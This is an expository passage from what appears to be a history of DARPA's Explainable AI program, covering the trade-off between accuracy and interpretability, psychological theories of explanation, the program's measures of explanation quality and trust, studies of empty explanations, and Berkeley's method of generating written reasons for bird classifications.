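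On overall accuracy, the best black box beat the best interpretable model by about one percentage point on each problem, 89% to 88%. But assessors could inspect only a quarter of the houses, so the share of truly expensive houses in the top-ranked quarter mattered more. On that measure, the best black box reached 85% and the best interpretable model 78%. The size of the gap between the two models therefore depends on how the user will apply the predictions.

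The finding about understanding is less secure than the one about accuracy. All participants, including those who used the black box without SHAP, received a summary of which inputs mattered most to the model. Asking them to name the most important input therefore partly tested whether they could read that summary, and some misunderstood the question. The black box in the user study was a random forest, which reached 78% on the houses, the same as the decision tree. A different black box reached 85%. The study therefore shows that a readable diagram does not guarantee understanding, but it does not show that the most accurate model was as easy to understand as the others.

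### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

In *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, Garouani, Mothe and colleagues (2025) review both Bell's study and a 2011 comparison by Ulf Johansson and colleagues. Johansson's group used 16 classification tasks from drug research. Random forests were the most accurate, but on average they beat the best interpretable method by less than 5%. A chemist choosing which compounds to test first might accept that loss of accuracy, but a hospital screening for a dangerous disease might not.

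Garouani and colleagues also experimented with building logical rules into neural networks. On census data about income, accuracy was 85.5% without rules, 85.9% with correct rules and 84.1% with wrong ones. With less training data, correct rules raised accuracy from 83.6% to 85.1%. Results on DNA sequences were similar. Human-readable knowledge can thus make a network more accurate, especially when training data are scarce. But the resulting model is still a neural network, and no users tested whether it was easier to understand.

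In the largest recent comparison, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), Billa, Orlandi and colleagues tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 tables of real data. A modern additive model and a method that searches for a formula to fit the data usually did best at predicting numbers. No method was consistently ahead at sorting cases into two categories. Models designed to be especially compact took much longer to train.

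Billa and colleagues left out black-box models, so they did not measure the trade-off between performance and explainability. They cite a study by Kruschel and colleagues as strong evidence against the trade-off for additive models. Their own results show that interpretable methods vary too much for a decision tree to represent them all, which is a different problem with DARPA's chart. Comparing a deep network with whichever interpretable method is convenient will tend to overstate the performance lost by using an interpretable model.

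Some newer methods let the user choose the balance between accuracy and explainability. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) adapts a pretrained network that makes predictions from tables. The adapted model predicts each new case as a weighted average of known cases, which the user can inspect. At the most accurate settings, the weight was spread over the equivalent of 11% to 29% of the known cases. In a table of 1,000 patients, that would mean reading 110 to 290 records to check one prediction. A user who wants to read fewer has to accept lower accuracy.

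This trade-off is real on a given task, but a better method can improve both sides of it. Averaged over 55 datasets, a version of the new method was about five percentage points more accurate than a standard method that looks up the most similar cases, when both used a comparable number of cases. As with Rudin's bird network, the user sees which cases the software treated as similar but not how the network judged their similarity.

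Another way to make a model explainable with less loss of accuracy is to choose inputs that people understand. *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations* (2026) reports that favoring such inputs kept a random forest's accuracy high. Participants chose which explanations they felt they understood better, but the study did not test whether they had understood them.

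This newer evidence supports Rudin, but all of it comes from tables or other structured records, where her case was already strongest. It leaves her argument largely untested for video, drones and language.

### The chart as a planning device

The best defense of the chart is that DARPA used it to plan research, not to report results. Gunning and Aha wrote that the program should give future developers more options across the "trade space" of performance and explainability. A program manager had to spread money across teams whose methods had different weaknesses, and a rough sketch was enough for that. DARPA also funded interpretable models, the kind of work Rudin wanted, as one of its three strategies. Its plan to compare the new systems with existing ones would have measured the loss of accuracy on particular tasks.

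This defense works for the chart's use in 2016, but not for its later use to show what the program achieved. In the July 2021 slides *Explainable AI (XAI)*, Matt Turek of DARPA presented the old chart as the state of the art "circa 2016", still marked "notional". The next slide added "XAI Techniques" to the same axes, again without a scale. In a later slide, Turek reported that Guided Zoom, a method from the Berkeley team that uses explanations to check a classifier's answers, had made image classification more accurate. Those figures measured only accuracy on three sets of photographs, not explainability, the chart's other axis.

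## Psychological theories of explanation in the program, 2017 to 2021

The program's psychology team disagreed with DARPA's chart, which treated explainability as a property of the learning method. In *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, Mueller, Veinott and colleagues (2021) write that explaining is a process by which two parties reach a shared understanding, so no statement, picture or example is an explanation in itself. On this view, the same heat map could explain a decision to one analyst but not to another.

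Besides Hoffman and Clancey, the team's core members were Gary Klein of the research company MacroCognition and Shane Mueller of Michigan Technological University. Klein was known for studying how firefighters and other experts make decisions under pressure. A four-year grant of $808,450 funded Mueller's share of the work, according to Michigan Tech.

The team finished its literature review of existing theories in February 2018, about three months before the deadline, and added nearly 200 references for the 2019 edition. Members also published four essays called "Explaining Explanation" in 2017 and 2018. According to Gunning and Aha's summary of the essays, users who want to know when to trust a system have to explore how it decides and performs, especially in borderline cases and when someone tries to fool it.

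### Explanations as guides to new cases

DARPA's call cited the psychologist Tania Lombrozo, who argued in *The structure and function of explanations* (2006) that explanations guide later reasoning. An explanation connects a new fact to what a person already believes and shows which features will matter in other cases. For example, suppose herring and tuna have a disease. People who know little about fish expect to find it in wolffish, which resemble herring and tuna. Fishing experts may reason that the tuna caught it by eating infected herring, and expect it in dolphins, which also eat herring.

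Bob Rehder tested this effect with invented categories, such as "Kehoe ants", so that participants had no prior knowledge of them. Without an explanation, participants expected animals that shared many features with the original to have the same property. When Rehder told them that a particular feature caused the property, they looked for that feature and almost ignored overall similarity.

This finding is relevant to DARPA's question "When do you fail?" An analyst who learns that the software mistook shadows for boxes can expect errors in other clips with long shadows, even clips that look different. But people can also generalize from a false explanation. Rehder's participants relied on the cause he gave them even though they could not check it. Lombrozo warned that explanations based on false beliefs can perpetuate errors.

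### "Why this rather than that?"

Tim Miller, a computer scientist then at the University of Melbourne, reviewed research from philosophy and psychology in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017). He coauthored the psychology team's fourth essay, which Clancey lists in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Research*, although he was not a member of the team.

Miller argued that explanations are contrastive. Someone who asks why an event happened usually wants to know why it happened rather than some other event, called the foil. The foil determines which causes belong in the answer. In one of his examples, a program labels a picture "spider" and the user asks why it did not choose "beetle". A suitable explanation is that the animal has eight legs, while beetles have six. The number of legs would not explain why the program did not choose "octopus", because an octopus also has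 eight.

DARPA had listed "Why did you do that?" and "Why not something else?" as separate questions. Miller argued that most questions of the first kind implicitly ask why one thing happened rather than another, so the software has to infer which alternative the user has in mind or let the user specify it. A saliency map often does neither. Rudin, for example, showed nearly identical maps for the labels "husky" and "flute".

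Mueller and Veinott compare contrast to a scientific experiment. If a researcher changes only one thing and the result changes, that thing caused the change. Methods that hide part of a photograph fit this description, but they compare two versions of the input, while users often ask about two possible labels for the same input.

Miller also found that people judge explanations by more than whether the stated cause is correct. Simplicity, generality and coherence can matter more, according to the summary of his work in the literature review by Mueller and colleagues. Users might therefore prefer a neat but false account of a neural network to a true one with many exceptions.

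### Feeling that one understands

People also overestimate how much they understand. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate their understanding of everyday devices, such as zippers and flush toilets. After writing step-by-step explanations of how some of the devices worked, participants rated their understanding lower. Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth.

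Mueller, Veinott and colleagues feared that XAI systems could strengthen the illusion of explanatory depth. More explanation may make users feel that a system is trustworthy without improving their understanding of it. A user's satisfaction with an explanation is therefore weak evidence that the user understands the system better. Asking people to explain the system themselves can expose gaps in their understanding, as it did when people were asked to explain how zippers work.

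According to Lombrozo, students who explain new material to themselves learn more than students who read it twice, think aloud or only find out whether their answers were right. The benefit is largest on problems that go beyond the material they studied.

Her review describes an experiment by Jennifer Amsterlaw and Henry Wellman, in which children had to predict where a bear would look for an object that someone had moved while the bear napped. Most three-year-olds choose the object's true location, because they don't yet understand that the bear has a false belief. One group solved 24 such problems over 12 sessions and had to explain each correct answer. Another group solved 24 problems but explained only half of them. The first group succeeded on a new type of problem, but the second did no better than children without training. But the second group also had fewer sessions, so the spacing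 of the lessons may account for some of the difference.

The literature review includes a study closer to DARPA's problem. In 1987 Dianne Berry and Donald Broadbent asked people to find out which factory was polluting a river by choosing which pollutants to test for, with recommendations from software. Participants who received an explanation and then had to explain the choice aloud did better than those who had to talk aloud without receiving one. They kept their advantage when they later worked without the software, as did participants who could ask the software "why" about individual recommendations. This suggests that explanations and self-explanation work well together, though the comparison does not show how much each contributed.

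The psychology team concluded that users will try to make sense of a system whatever its designers show them, so designers should give them useful material for doing so instead of what the team called "spoon feeding". In interviews for *The Stakeholder Playbook for Explaining AI Systems* by Hoffman, Klein and colleagues (2021), some people who worked with AI said they would rather dive in and play with a system than be spoon-fed an explanation, though this preference does not show that they would learn more that way.

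### Peirce and the search for a plausible story

The team based its account of how people explain things to themselves partly on the work of Charles Sanders Peirce, an American philosopher and logician who died in 1914. Peirce used the term "abduction" for reasoning from a surprising observation to a hypothesis that would explain it. In a common modern version, a person concludes that a hypothesis is probably true because it would explain the facts and no other hypothesis explains them as well.

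*Explaining AI as an Exploratory Process* (Hoffman, Clancey and Mueller, 2020) argues that Peirce had in mind a longer process than a single inference, and reconstructs five steps from his writings. A person notices something surprising, thinks of one or more explanations, judges how plausible they are, settles on one (always provisionally), and continues to test it against new cases.

One example is an expert in identifying antibodies in blood, whom researchers interviewed in the 1980s about cases she had initially misdiagnosed. She knew that people tend to overestimate how likely a hypothesis is, so she checked how common each condition was. She also looked for evidence that would contradict her diagnosis and checked how the technician had performed the test.

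This kind of reasoning is hard to automate. Tom Bylander and colleagues proved in 1991 that finding the best explanation is NP-hard in general, which means no known method can solve every large case in a reasonable time. The user of an AI system has an easier task, because a plausible explanation that survives some testing may be good enough.

### The team's model of explaining

The psychology team combined Peirce's steps with Klein's research on experts. In Klein's "data/frame" model, a person forms an initial picture of a situation, called a frame. The frame determines which facts seem relevant, and those facts may force the person to adjust or abandon it. Klein, Hoffman and Mueller adapted the idea to AI in 2019 as the "Plausibility Cycle". After a surprise, the user constructs a story about what the system did, notices gaps in it, tries to fill them, and tests the result. Sometimes this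 produces an insight that resolves the surprise and changes the user's mental model.

The team also collected real cases to see how people explain things outside the laboratory. In *Modeling the Process by Which People Try to Explain Complex Things*, Klein, Hoffman and colleagues (2021) analyzed 73 of these cases, focusing on explanations of complex systems and technologies. They developed separate models for local explaining (why a device did something surprising) and global explaining (how the device works). In both, the explainer has to consider what the learner already knows and find out whether the learner is satisfied.

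The cases are good evidence of how people explain things to other people, but they don't establish whether software that followed the models would improve anyone's decisions. A learner who is satisfied with an explanation may also still be under the illusion of explanatory depth, believing they understand something better than they do.

A master's thesis by Lamia Alam, who worked with Mueller, provides some experimental support. She tested explanations in a simulated medical diagnosis system. The explanations affected users' trust and satisfaction only at critical points, when the system was making errors or changing its diagnosis. Explanations of single decisions improved immediate satisfaction, while explanations of the whole system affected how well users thought they understood it at the end. Written reasons alone did not improve satisfaction. The timing result fits the team's principle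 that surprise triggers the need for an explanation, and that a system should not explain everything all the time.

### One false alarm, step by step

Suppose the analyst's software labels a clip "loading", but she sees only two parked trucks. She had assumed that the software detects people carrying things, so the label surprises her, and she wants to know why it is "loading" rather than "parked".

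A heat map highlights the ground between the trucks, where branch shadows are moving. She guesses that the software mistook the shadows for people. But her guess doesn't explain why the software correctly labeled other clips she remembers of trucks parked under trees. She finds those clips and sees that they are from around noon, when the shadows were short.

She can now predict that the software will raise more false alarms in the late afternoon. She looks at 20 late-afternoon clips of parked trucks and finds that it labeled 9 of them "loading". It made the same mistake in only 1 of 20 clips from around noon. She decides to check its late-afternoon alarms more carefully. If the error rates had been similar, she would have needed another explanation.

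Her test does not prove that shadows caused the errors, since the afternoon clips might also come from a different camera. A better test would be to remove the shadows from a clip and run the software again. She could do that only if the interface let her change the input.

The heat map started her investigation, but she needed other clips and their correct labels to finish it. The team's Self-Explanation Scorecard ranks the kinds of help a system can offer on eight levels. From lowest to highest, they are no explanation, highlighted features, examples of successes, a general description of how the system works, its reasoning, examples of failures, comparisons, and diagnoses of why it failed. The heat map is on the second level, and the analyst's conclusion would be on the eighth. Mueller, Veinott and colleagues supposed that higher levels usually help users more.

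Exploration also takes time, so an analyst with hours of video to review could not investigate every false alarm this way. The method seems better suited to training or to recurring errors.

### Lessons from tutoring software

Researchers had faced similar problems since the 1970s in their work on intelligent tutoring systems, which are programs that adapt their teaching to each student. One of them, Clancey, had built a teaching program on MYCIN's rules. These researchers had learned that a tutor needs a model of what the student believes as well as knowledge of the subject.

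Hoffman, Clancey and Mueller describe a physics tutor that Maxim Makatchev and colleagues developed in 2004. A student wrote a short essay about a physics problem, and the software converted the essay into statements. It treated these as an incomplete and possibly incorrect proof and searched for the most plausible way to complete it. This let the tutor find gaps and misconceptions and choose what to address next. An explanation system could do something similar by asking an analyst what she thinks the software detected, and then showing her a case that contradicts her answer.

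They also point out that many early tutoring researchers mistook the program's model of the student for the student's actual thinking. A program might predict a student's answers correctly and still be wrong about how the student arrived at them. XAI researchers who model their users face the same problem, which Rudin had raised about approximations of black boxes.

Another tutoring system required trainees to list several hypotheses and the evidence for and against each one. The psychology team wanted XAI systems to make their users do the explaining, as this one did.

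Hoffman and colleagues wrote that most XAI researchers avoided modeling the user, which they found understandable because user modeling would have added language understanding, dialogue and general world knowledge to an already hard problem. DARPA had also limited such work in its call, where Gunning wrote that the program would not fund user modeling or personalization for their own sake, though teams could use them to design explanations.

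### The planned computational model

The psychology team also had to give DARPA the computational model for predicting how well the other teams' explanations worked. The call required the team to demonstrate such predictions in each year of the second phase and deliver the software at the end.

Such a model might predict, for example, that users would correctly anticipate a classifier's answers 60% of the time with heat maps and 75% with contrasting examples. The evaluator could compare these figures with results from real users. If the predictions were accurate, developers could use the model to discard weak designs before recruiting anyone to test them.

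By 2019 the plan had changed from a computational model to a "theoretical model", according to the schedule in Gunning and Aha's article. The team no longer had to demonstrate prediction every year, and was now to refine and test its model "to support system development and evaluation". A diagram of how explanations affect users could meet that description without making numerical predictions.

The team nevertheless continued its computational work, which Hoffman, Klein and Mueller (2018) had listed among their plans in *Explaining Explanation for "Explainable AI"*. Mueller (2020) presented a model in *Development of a computational model of explanation to support Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. The model combines two kinds of learning, which he linked to psychologists' distinction between intuitive "System 1" and deliberate "System 2" thinking.

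In the first kind, the user adjusts expectations a little after each success or failure. Suppose the analyst starts out giving the software a 90% chance of being right about late-afternoon clips, and lowers that estimate by a fifth after every error. Her estimate falls to 72%, then 58%, then 46%, so it takes three errors for her to expect the software to be wrong more often than right. In the second kind, she forms and tests a hypothesis, such as the one about shadows, and reorganizes what she believes. She might then change her expectations for all late-afternoon clips after a single error. Deliberate thinking is usually slower than intuition, but here it could let her learn from fewer cases.

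Mueller connected the second kind of learning to knowledge spaces, a mathematical theory that describes a person's knowledge as the set of things the person has mastered. Only some sets are possible. For example, the analyst could know that the software fails in the late afternoon without knowing why, but she could not know why without knowing that it fails then. In such a model, a good explanation would move her from one possible set to a larger one.

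XAITK, the program's software website, lists a computational cognitive model among the team's contributions in *Psychological Models of Explanatory Reasoning*. Under DARPA's call, the model's purpose was to make predictions that could be compared with the other teams' results, but neither that list nor Mueller's abstract reports that anyone made the comparison.

Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) later returned to the idea in *CoAX*, where they proposed a cognitive model of how people understand explanations that assign importance to each input. They developed it because recent studies had found that users still struggle to use AI explanations effectively.

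### Which teams used psychology

Several development teams based their designs on psychological theories, though mostly not on the IHMC team's model. Rutgers did so most directly with Bayesian teaching, a method that comes from research on how a teacher should choose examples so that a learner draws the right conclusion. XAITK's *Capabilities by Tag* describes it as a framework based on cognitive science.

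Oregon State designed its interface using information foraging theory, which holds that people look for information somewhat as animals look for food, following cues that suggest the most value for the least effort. The PARC team used ACT-R, an established model of human thinking, and tried to build common ground between the user and the drone software about what the terms in an explanation mean.

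Other teams built assumptions about the user into their explanations. Berkeley planned to use a model of the user's beliefs to select explanations, and UCLA planned to represent both those beliefs and the user's mental model of the system. These plans came closest to following the lesson from tutoring software. Raytheon BBN drew on theories of argument and teaching, and its interface included reasons for rejecting other answers, in line with Miller's account.

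The Charles River team presented *Evaluation of an AI System Explanation Interface* (Tittle, Niehaus and colleagues, 2019) at a conference on naturalistic decision making, Klein's field, which studies how experts decide in real situations. The team's interface used a causal model to explain the output of a pedestrian detector.

The remaining designs show less evidence of psychological theory. Gunning and Aha describe the work at Carnegie Mellon, Texas A&M and the University of Texas at Dallas mainly in terms of algorithms and displays. SRI took inspiration from research on visual attention, which concerns how people see rather than how they explain. The Dallas team supported exploration without citing a theory of it, through an interface that let users correct the model and suggest other explanations.

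Patrick Shafto of the Rutgers team had already worked on Bayesian teaching, so DARPA was again extending earlier research. The IHMC team influenced the evaluation more directly, because the Naval Research Laboratory used the IHMC team's model of the explanation process to decide what to measure in every team's experiments.

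## How the program measured explanations, 2017 to 2019

An engineer can measure a classifier's accuracy by running it on labeled clips and counting the right answers. Gunning and Aha wrote that it would be convenient to measure explainability automatically too, but that what matters is how much an explanation helps the system's users. Software can count the words in an explanation or the rules in a list, but DARPA needed psychological experiments to establish whether reading them helps an analyst catch the next false alarm.

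In the call, Gunning described three planned levels of testing: automated checks that developers could run at any time, tests on Mechanical Turk perhaps once a month, and yearly experiments in which people would do more complex tasks.

The Naval Research Laboratory, the independent evaluator, prepared a framework for these experiments with help from the psychology team. The framework was only a template in the first phase, when the teams evaluated their own systems. A team that tests its own system has an interest in the result and makes many choices that could affect it, such as how hard to make the task. Under the call, the laboratory would take over more of the work in the second phase, including the test data, the human subjects, the ethics approvals and the analysis.

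### Five measures and four conditions

The framework has a separate category for the model's accuracy, to show whether making the model explainable had made it less accurate. It also has five measures for the explanations, which the examples below apply to the truck software.

| Measure | Sample question or task |
|---|---|
| Explanation goodness | An independent researcher answers yes or no: is the explanation sufficiently detailed? |
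| Explanation satisfaction | The analyst rates, from 1 to 5, whether the explanation is useful to her goals. |
| Mental model | The analyst predicts how the software will label a new clip and says why. |
| Task performance | The analyst decides which flagged clips to report, and the evaluator counts her correct decisions. |
| Appropriate trust | The analyst accepts or rejects each label, and the evaluator checks whether she accepts the right ones and rejects the wrong ones. |

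Gunning's 2016 list ended with an "extra credit" item, the user's ability to correct the system, and did not include goodness. Gunning and Aha left the extra credit item out of their 2019 table of measures.

In *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018), the psychology team of Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues hypothesized that good and satisfying explanations give users a good mental model, which leads to appropriate trust and better performance. They warned against assuming that each step follows from the one before. In a 1984 experiment by Berry and Broadbent, people learned to control a simulated industrial process well while understanding it poorly or even incorrectly. Because these outcomes may not occur together, a team has to measure each one and cannot infer performance from satisfaction.

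The framework also set out four conditions to compare. In one, people used the team's system without explanations. In another, they received an explanation with every recommendation or action. In a third, they received partial explanations, from which the team had removed some features to learn which ones mattered. In the control condition, people used a state-of-the-art system that could not produce explanations.

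Two of these conditions have no explanations, and a team needs both. Suppose, in a hypothetical case, that analysts decide correctly on 74% of clips using the new system with explanations, 66% using it without them, and 70% using the conventional system. The explanations add eight percentage points, but switching from the conventional system to the new one adds only four, because analysts do worse with the new system when neither system gives explanations. A team that didn't test the conventional system would report the eight-point gain.

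Teams adapted the conditions to their tasks. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021), by the Charles River team, describes a study in which people did a task in the strategy game StarCraft II first alone, then with an AI helper before any explanation, and then with the helper after explanations. People may improve in such a sequence just from practice, but the team reported no evidence of significant improvement without explanations.

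### The goodness checklist and the satisfaction scale

Hoffman and Mueller's group distinguished an explanation's goodness, which a researcher can judge by reading it, from satisfaction, which only a user can report after working with the system. The goodness checklist has seven yes-or-no questions about whether the explanation helps the reader understand the software, is satisfying, has enough detail, is complete enough, helps the reader use the software, and shows how accurate and how trustworthy the software is. People who did not build the system should fill it in.

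Like Gunning's 2016 list, the checklist leaves out whether the explanation matches what the model computed. This is surprising, because *Conceptual Model and Measurement Issues for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, 2019) put this property, fidelity, first in a list of criteria for good explanations, drawn from the research literature. However, someone would have to experiment on the model to assess fidelity, because an outside judge could not do so just by reading.

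The satisfaction scale has eight statements, such as "This explanation lets me judge when I should trust and not trust" the software. Users rate each from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

Hoffman and colleagues asked 35 people at a DARPA meeting of XAI researchers whether each of nine statements was essential for measuring satisfaction, useful but not essential, or unnecessary. They counted both "essential" and "useful" as endorsements, which was more lenient than the original method, which counts only "essential". They then scored each statement on a scale where 0 means that half of the raters endorsed it and 1 means that all of them did. The average was 0.60 among computer scientists and 0.43 among people with doctorates. They cited a recommended minimum of 0.50 but accepted the lower figure because they had many raters. They dropped a statement about irrelevant details that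 many raters found confusing.

They then used Cronbach's alpha, which is high when people who agree with one statement tend to agree with the others, to check whether the statements were consistent with one another. Alpha was 0.86, which is good, but a set of statements can be consistent without measuring what its designers intended.

The most relevant test checked whether good explanations scored higher on the scale than bad ones. Eight students and junior researchers at IHMC rated explanations of everyday technology, such as cruise control. Experts had written the good explanations, and the researchers wrote the bad ones, making them sparse, with irrelevant details and some errors. Good explanations scored 42.75 on average and bad ones 30.00. With so few people, chance alone could produce a difference this large almost 8% of the time, and researchers usually require less than 5%. The average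 for good explanations is higher than 40, the maximum on the published scale of eight statements, so the participants apparently used a different version.

Hoffman and colleagues concluded that the scale was valid, but their evidence suggests only that people notice when an explanation is obviously poor. They did not test fluent explanations that were empty or false, which are a greater danger for an analyst.

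*Measures for explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2023), the journal version, gives the scales in enough detail for other researchers to use them. The title's change from "metrics" to "measures" fits a distinction in the 2018 text, where a measure is a scale and a metric is a threshold on it. A suitable threshold depends on the task. For example, a 90% success rate would be worrying for a surgeon who specializes in carpal tunnel syndrome but miraculous for a spinal surgeon. Hoffman and colleagues wrote that "metrics come from policy" and did not propose any. Gunning and Aha's table of measures has no thresholds either, so a team could report that its explanations helped without having to show a minimum improvement.

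### Finding out what users believe about the system

A mental model is harder to measure because people cannot always put what they know into words. The 2018 paper lists about a dozen methods. Users can, for example, think aloud while they work, draw a diagram of the system, pick the explanation closest to their own beliefs, or look for errors researchers have planted in an explanation. Thinking aloud produces detailed information but takes a long time to transcribe and analyze. Picking an explanation is quick but subject to the illusion of explanatory depth.

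In the prediction task, one of the easiest to run, the user sees a new case and predicts what the system will do. Hoffman and colleagues recommended also asking for a confidence rating and a written reason, because a user can predict correctly by luck. An analyst who expects the label "loading" because she sees a forklift has a different mental model from one who expects it because of the long shadows, even if both are right.

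Researchers can score a user's written answer by breaking an expert's explanation into separate statements and counting how many of them the user includes. The paper's expert explanation of cruise control contains six statements, one of which is that the control unit calculates the car's speed. A user who includes three of them would score 50% for completeness.

Hoffman and colleagues advised using more than one method because different methods can give different results. To save work, a team could give the mental-model tasks to only 10 or 12 participants. If the quality of these participants' mental models matched their performance, later studies could measure performance alone.

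### Trust ratings and actual reliance

To measure trust, the psychology team reviewed existing questionnaires. Many items, such as whether a robot is friendly or a system has "integrity", did not suit AI explanations. Most of the items the team recommended came from a 2009 questionnaire about cruise control by Béatrice Cahour and Jean-François Forzy. Users rate their confidence in a tool and how predictable, reliable and efficient it is.

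Hoffman and colleagues wanted researchers to ask users repeatedly about their trust during an experiment, because trust changes and a single rating at the end would miss the changes. For example, a user may come to trust a classifier for good reasons, see it make a mistake no person would make, and then distrust all its answers, including the many that are right.

Even repeated ratings measure only how much people trust a system, not whether they trust it at the right times. To measure that, researchers have to compare the user's decisions with the system's errors. In the following invented example, an AI answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. Because each question has only two possible answers, a user who rejects a wrong answer gets the right one.

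| | User A | User B |
|---|---|---|
| AI answers accepted | 100 | 80 |
| Right answers accepted, out of 80 | 80 | 72 |
| Wrong answers rejected, out of 20 | 0 | 12 |
| Correct final decisions | 80 | 84 |

User A accepts every answer and would probably give the AI a high trust rating. User B relies on the AI less but gets 4 more questions right, because she catches 12 bad answers and wrongly rejects only 8 good ones.

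Relying less on the system does not in itself improve decisions. A user who rejected 20 answers at random would accept as many as User B. On average, that user would reject 16 right answers and only 4 wrong ones, and make 68 correct decisions.

User B's score doesn't show that explanations helped her, either, because she may already have known the subject. If similar users also scored 84 without explanations, the explanations didn't improve her score.

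### The first evaluations and the end of the common tests

According to DARPA, the teams demonstrated early versions of their systems in May 2018 and presented results from pilot studies. The first formal evaluations followed that fall, and the teams saw the results at a program meeting in the winter of 2019.

Little about those results is public. Gunning and Aha's article covers the teams' progress only up to the evaluations. They report that SRI's explanations had substantially improved users' performance in initial studies, and that Rutgers's explanations had helped people reason more accurately about a model of unfamiliar images, but they give no figures. Ben Glickenhaus and Justin Karneeb of Knexus Research wrote a report with Aha about the first phase, dated May 16, 2019. Turek cites it in his 2021 slides beside totals and conclusions for the whole program, but he doesn't give separate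 ones for the first phase.

By then DARPA had loosened its plan for common tests. In November 2017, Gunning's schedule still listed the second phase as "Comparative Evaluations" and had the teams refine their systems "against common problems". In their 2019 schedule, Gunning and Aha listed "Government Evaluations" instead and did not mention common problems. They give no reason for this change or for letting the developers help select the problems. The call had left some room for both, since the number and nature of the problems would depend on the teams' approaches.

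Results from teams that shared a test problem might have been partly comparable. Berkeley, SRI, Raytheon BBN and Rutgers all listed visual question answering among their first test problems, and Berkeley, Charles River and Oregon State all listed StarCraft II. But teams using the same game could still set different tasks. The Charles River team built a custom minigame for its main study, with an AI helper whose strengths and weaknesses suited the experiment.

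Without common tests, each team could find out whether its explanations helped its own users, but DARPA could not tell which method worked best. Suppose one team's explanations raise the share of correct decisions about bird photographs from 60% to 75%, and another's raise the share of correct decisions about a driving simulator from 88% to 92%. The first method may be better, or the bird task may have left more room for improvement. Differences in the users, the accuracy of the two models or the wording of the questions could also explain the result.

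Hoffman and colleagues had suggested comparing different systems on equal terms by counting how many cases users must work through before they reach a set standard. This gives every system a score in the same unit, but working through 30 photographs does not involve the same amount of learning as working through 30 drone missions.

*Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of user studies, reports that many researchers in the wider field were still designing their own evaluation methods years later.

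### Satisfaction with empty explanations

Researchers outside the program have often relied on user satisfaction, the easiest of the five measures. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) cites a review by Lopes and colleagues, who found that much of the literature evaluates explanations by asking users how satisfied they are. The main objection is that people may be satisfied with an explanation that tells them nothing, which researchers call a "placebic" explanation. In a small 2019 study of a nutrition app, Malin Eiband and colleagues found that placebic explanations raised users' trust about as much as real ones did.

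In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) tested the objection with chess puzzles. They recruited people on Mechanical Turk to practice two tactics: the fork, in which one piece attacks two others at once, and the pin, in which a piece cannot move without exposing a more valuable one behind it. Each person had up to ten practice puzzles, then five test puzzles without help.

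During practice, all participants received recommended moves and were told they came from an AI agent. One group received only the moves. A second group also received empty explanations, such as "This move is the most advantageous," and a third received useful ones, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn." The researchers wrote all the explanations, so the study concerns how people respond to explanations, not how well software generates them.

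The score for each puzzle was 1/√(moves × seconds). Someone who needed two moves and 30 seconds would get 1/√60, or about 0.129.

| Group | Average practice score | Average test score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 0.119 | 0.110 | −7.3% |
| Empty explanations | 0.130 | 0.102 | −21.3% |
| Useful explanations | 0.126 | 0.129 | +2.2% |

People who had received useful explanations did significantly better on the test than those who had received empty ones (p = 0.024, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 2% of the time). But the groups did not differ significantly in their satisfaction with the practice or the agent, or in how they rated the agent's ability to explain, so the questionnaire alone would not have shown the difference in learning.

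Shymanski and colleagues had also predicted that empty explanations would make people more satisfied than no explanations. Their data did not support this, although they present it as demonstrated in their abstract. They suspect that the explanations annoyed some users because the rest of the screen blurred whenever an explanation appeared. Useful explanations also did not produce significantly better test scores than no explanations.

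The study has other weaknesses. The researchers removed 163 of 371 test attempts because they were unfinished, too slow or full of mistakes. The remaining results covered 70 of the 108 people who began the practice puzzles, and the people who gave up may have differed between groups. With only about 30 questionnaires per group, the lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that people found empty and useful explanations equally satisfying. The study is good evidence that satisfaction ratings can fail to detect a useful explanation, but evidence that empty explanations raise ratings has to come from other studies, such as Eiband's small one.

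DARPA's framework offered some protection because it also measured understanding and performance, but none of its four conditions included an empty explanation. The partial explanations came closest, but they contained real information about the model. A team that compared explanations only with no explanation could not tell whether users liked the information or just liked being told something. This limits what DARPA could conclude from its later finding that users prefer systems that explain their decisions. Shymanski and colleagues propose using empty explanations as the baseline, much as drug trials use placebos.

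Hoffman and colleagues had seen part of the problem in 2018, when they wrote that many users might be satisfied with shallow explanations. In the same passage, they suggested that the most powerful test of a system might be how easily people could be persuaded to adopt it. Explanations that make people comfortable without informing them could score well on such a test.

Prediction tasks have a similar weakness. Buçinca and Gajos (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran two online experiments and a study in which people thought aloud. Results from tasks in which people predicted the AI's answer did not indicate how people would perform when they made actual decisions with its help, and neither did their ratings of trust and preference. An analyst might therefore learn to predict when the software will output "loading" and still be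 no better at deciding which trucks to report.

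## Explaining image classifiers and visual question answering, 2016 to 2021

The Berkeley, SRI and Raytheon BBN teams tried to explain how deep networks named a bird or an activity in a photograph, or answered a written question about it. Most of the explanations were written reasons or saliency maps. The teams often tested whether the explanations helped people, but less often tested whether the explanations matched what the networks had computed.

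### Written reasons for naming a bird

Berkeley's method of training a second network to write the reasons is older than the program. In *Generating Visual Explanations*, Hendricks, Akata and colleagues (2016) started with a classifier that could tell 200 species of North American birds apart with 84% accuracy. The second network then completed sentences such as "This is a western grebe because...". Each sentence had to be true of the photograph and distinguish the species from others. For example, western grebes and Laysan albatrosses both have a white neck and a black back, but only the grebe has a red eye.

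The training objective has one part for each requirement. For relevance to the image, the network learns to predict the next word of a sentence that a person wrote about a photograph, given the photograph, the species and the sentence's preceding words. The relevance loss, L, is high when the network assigns a low probability to the word the person wrote next. Lowering it makes the network's sentences more like those people write about such pictures.

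For the power to tell species apart, the network writes a sentence of its own. A separate program reads the sentence, without seeing the photograph, and guesses the species. The reward, R, is the probability that this program gives to the correct species. Training minimizes

L − λR,

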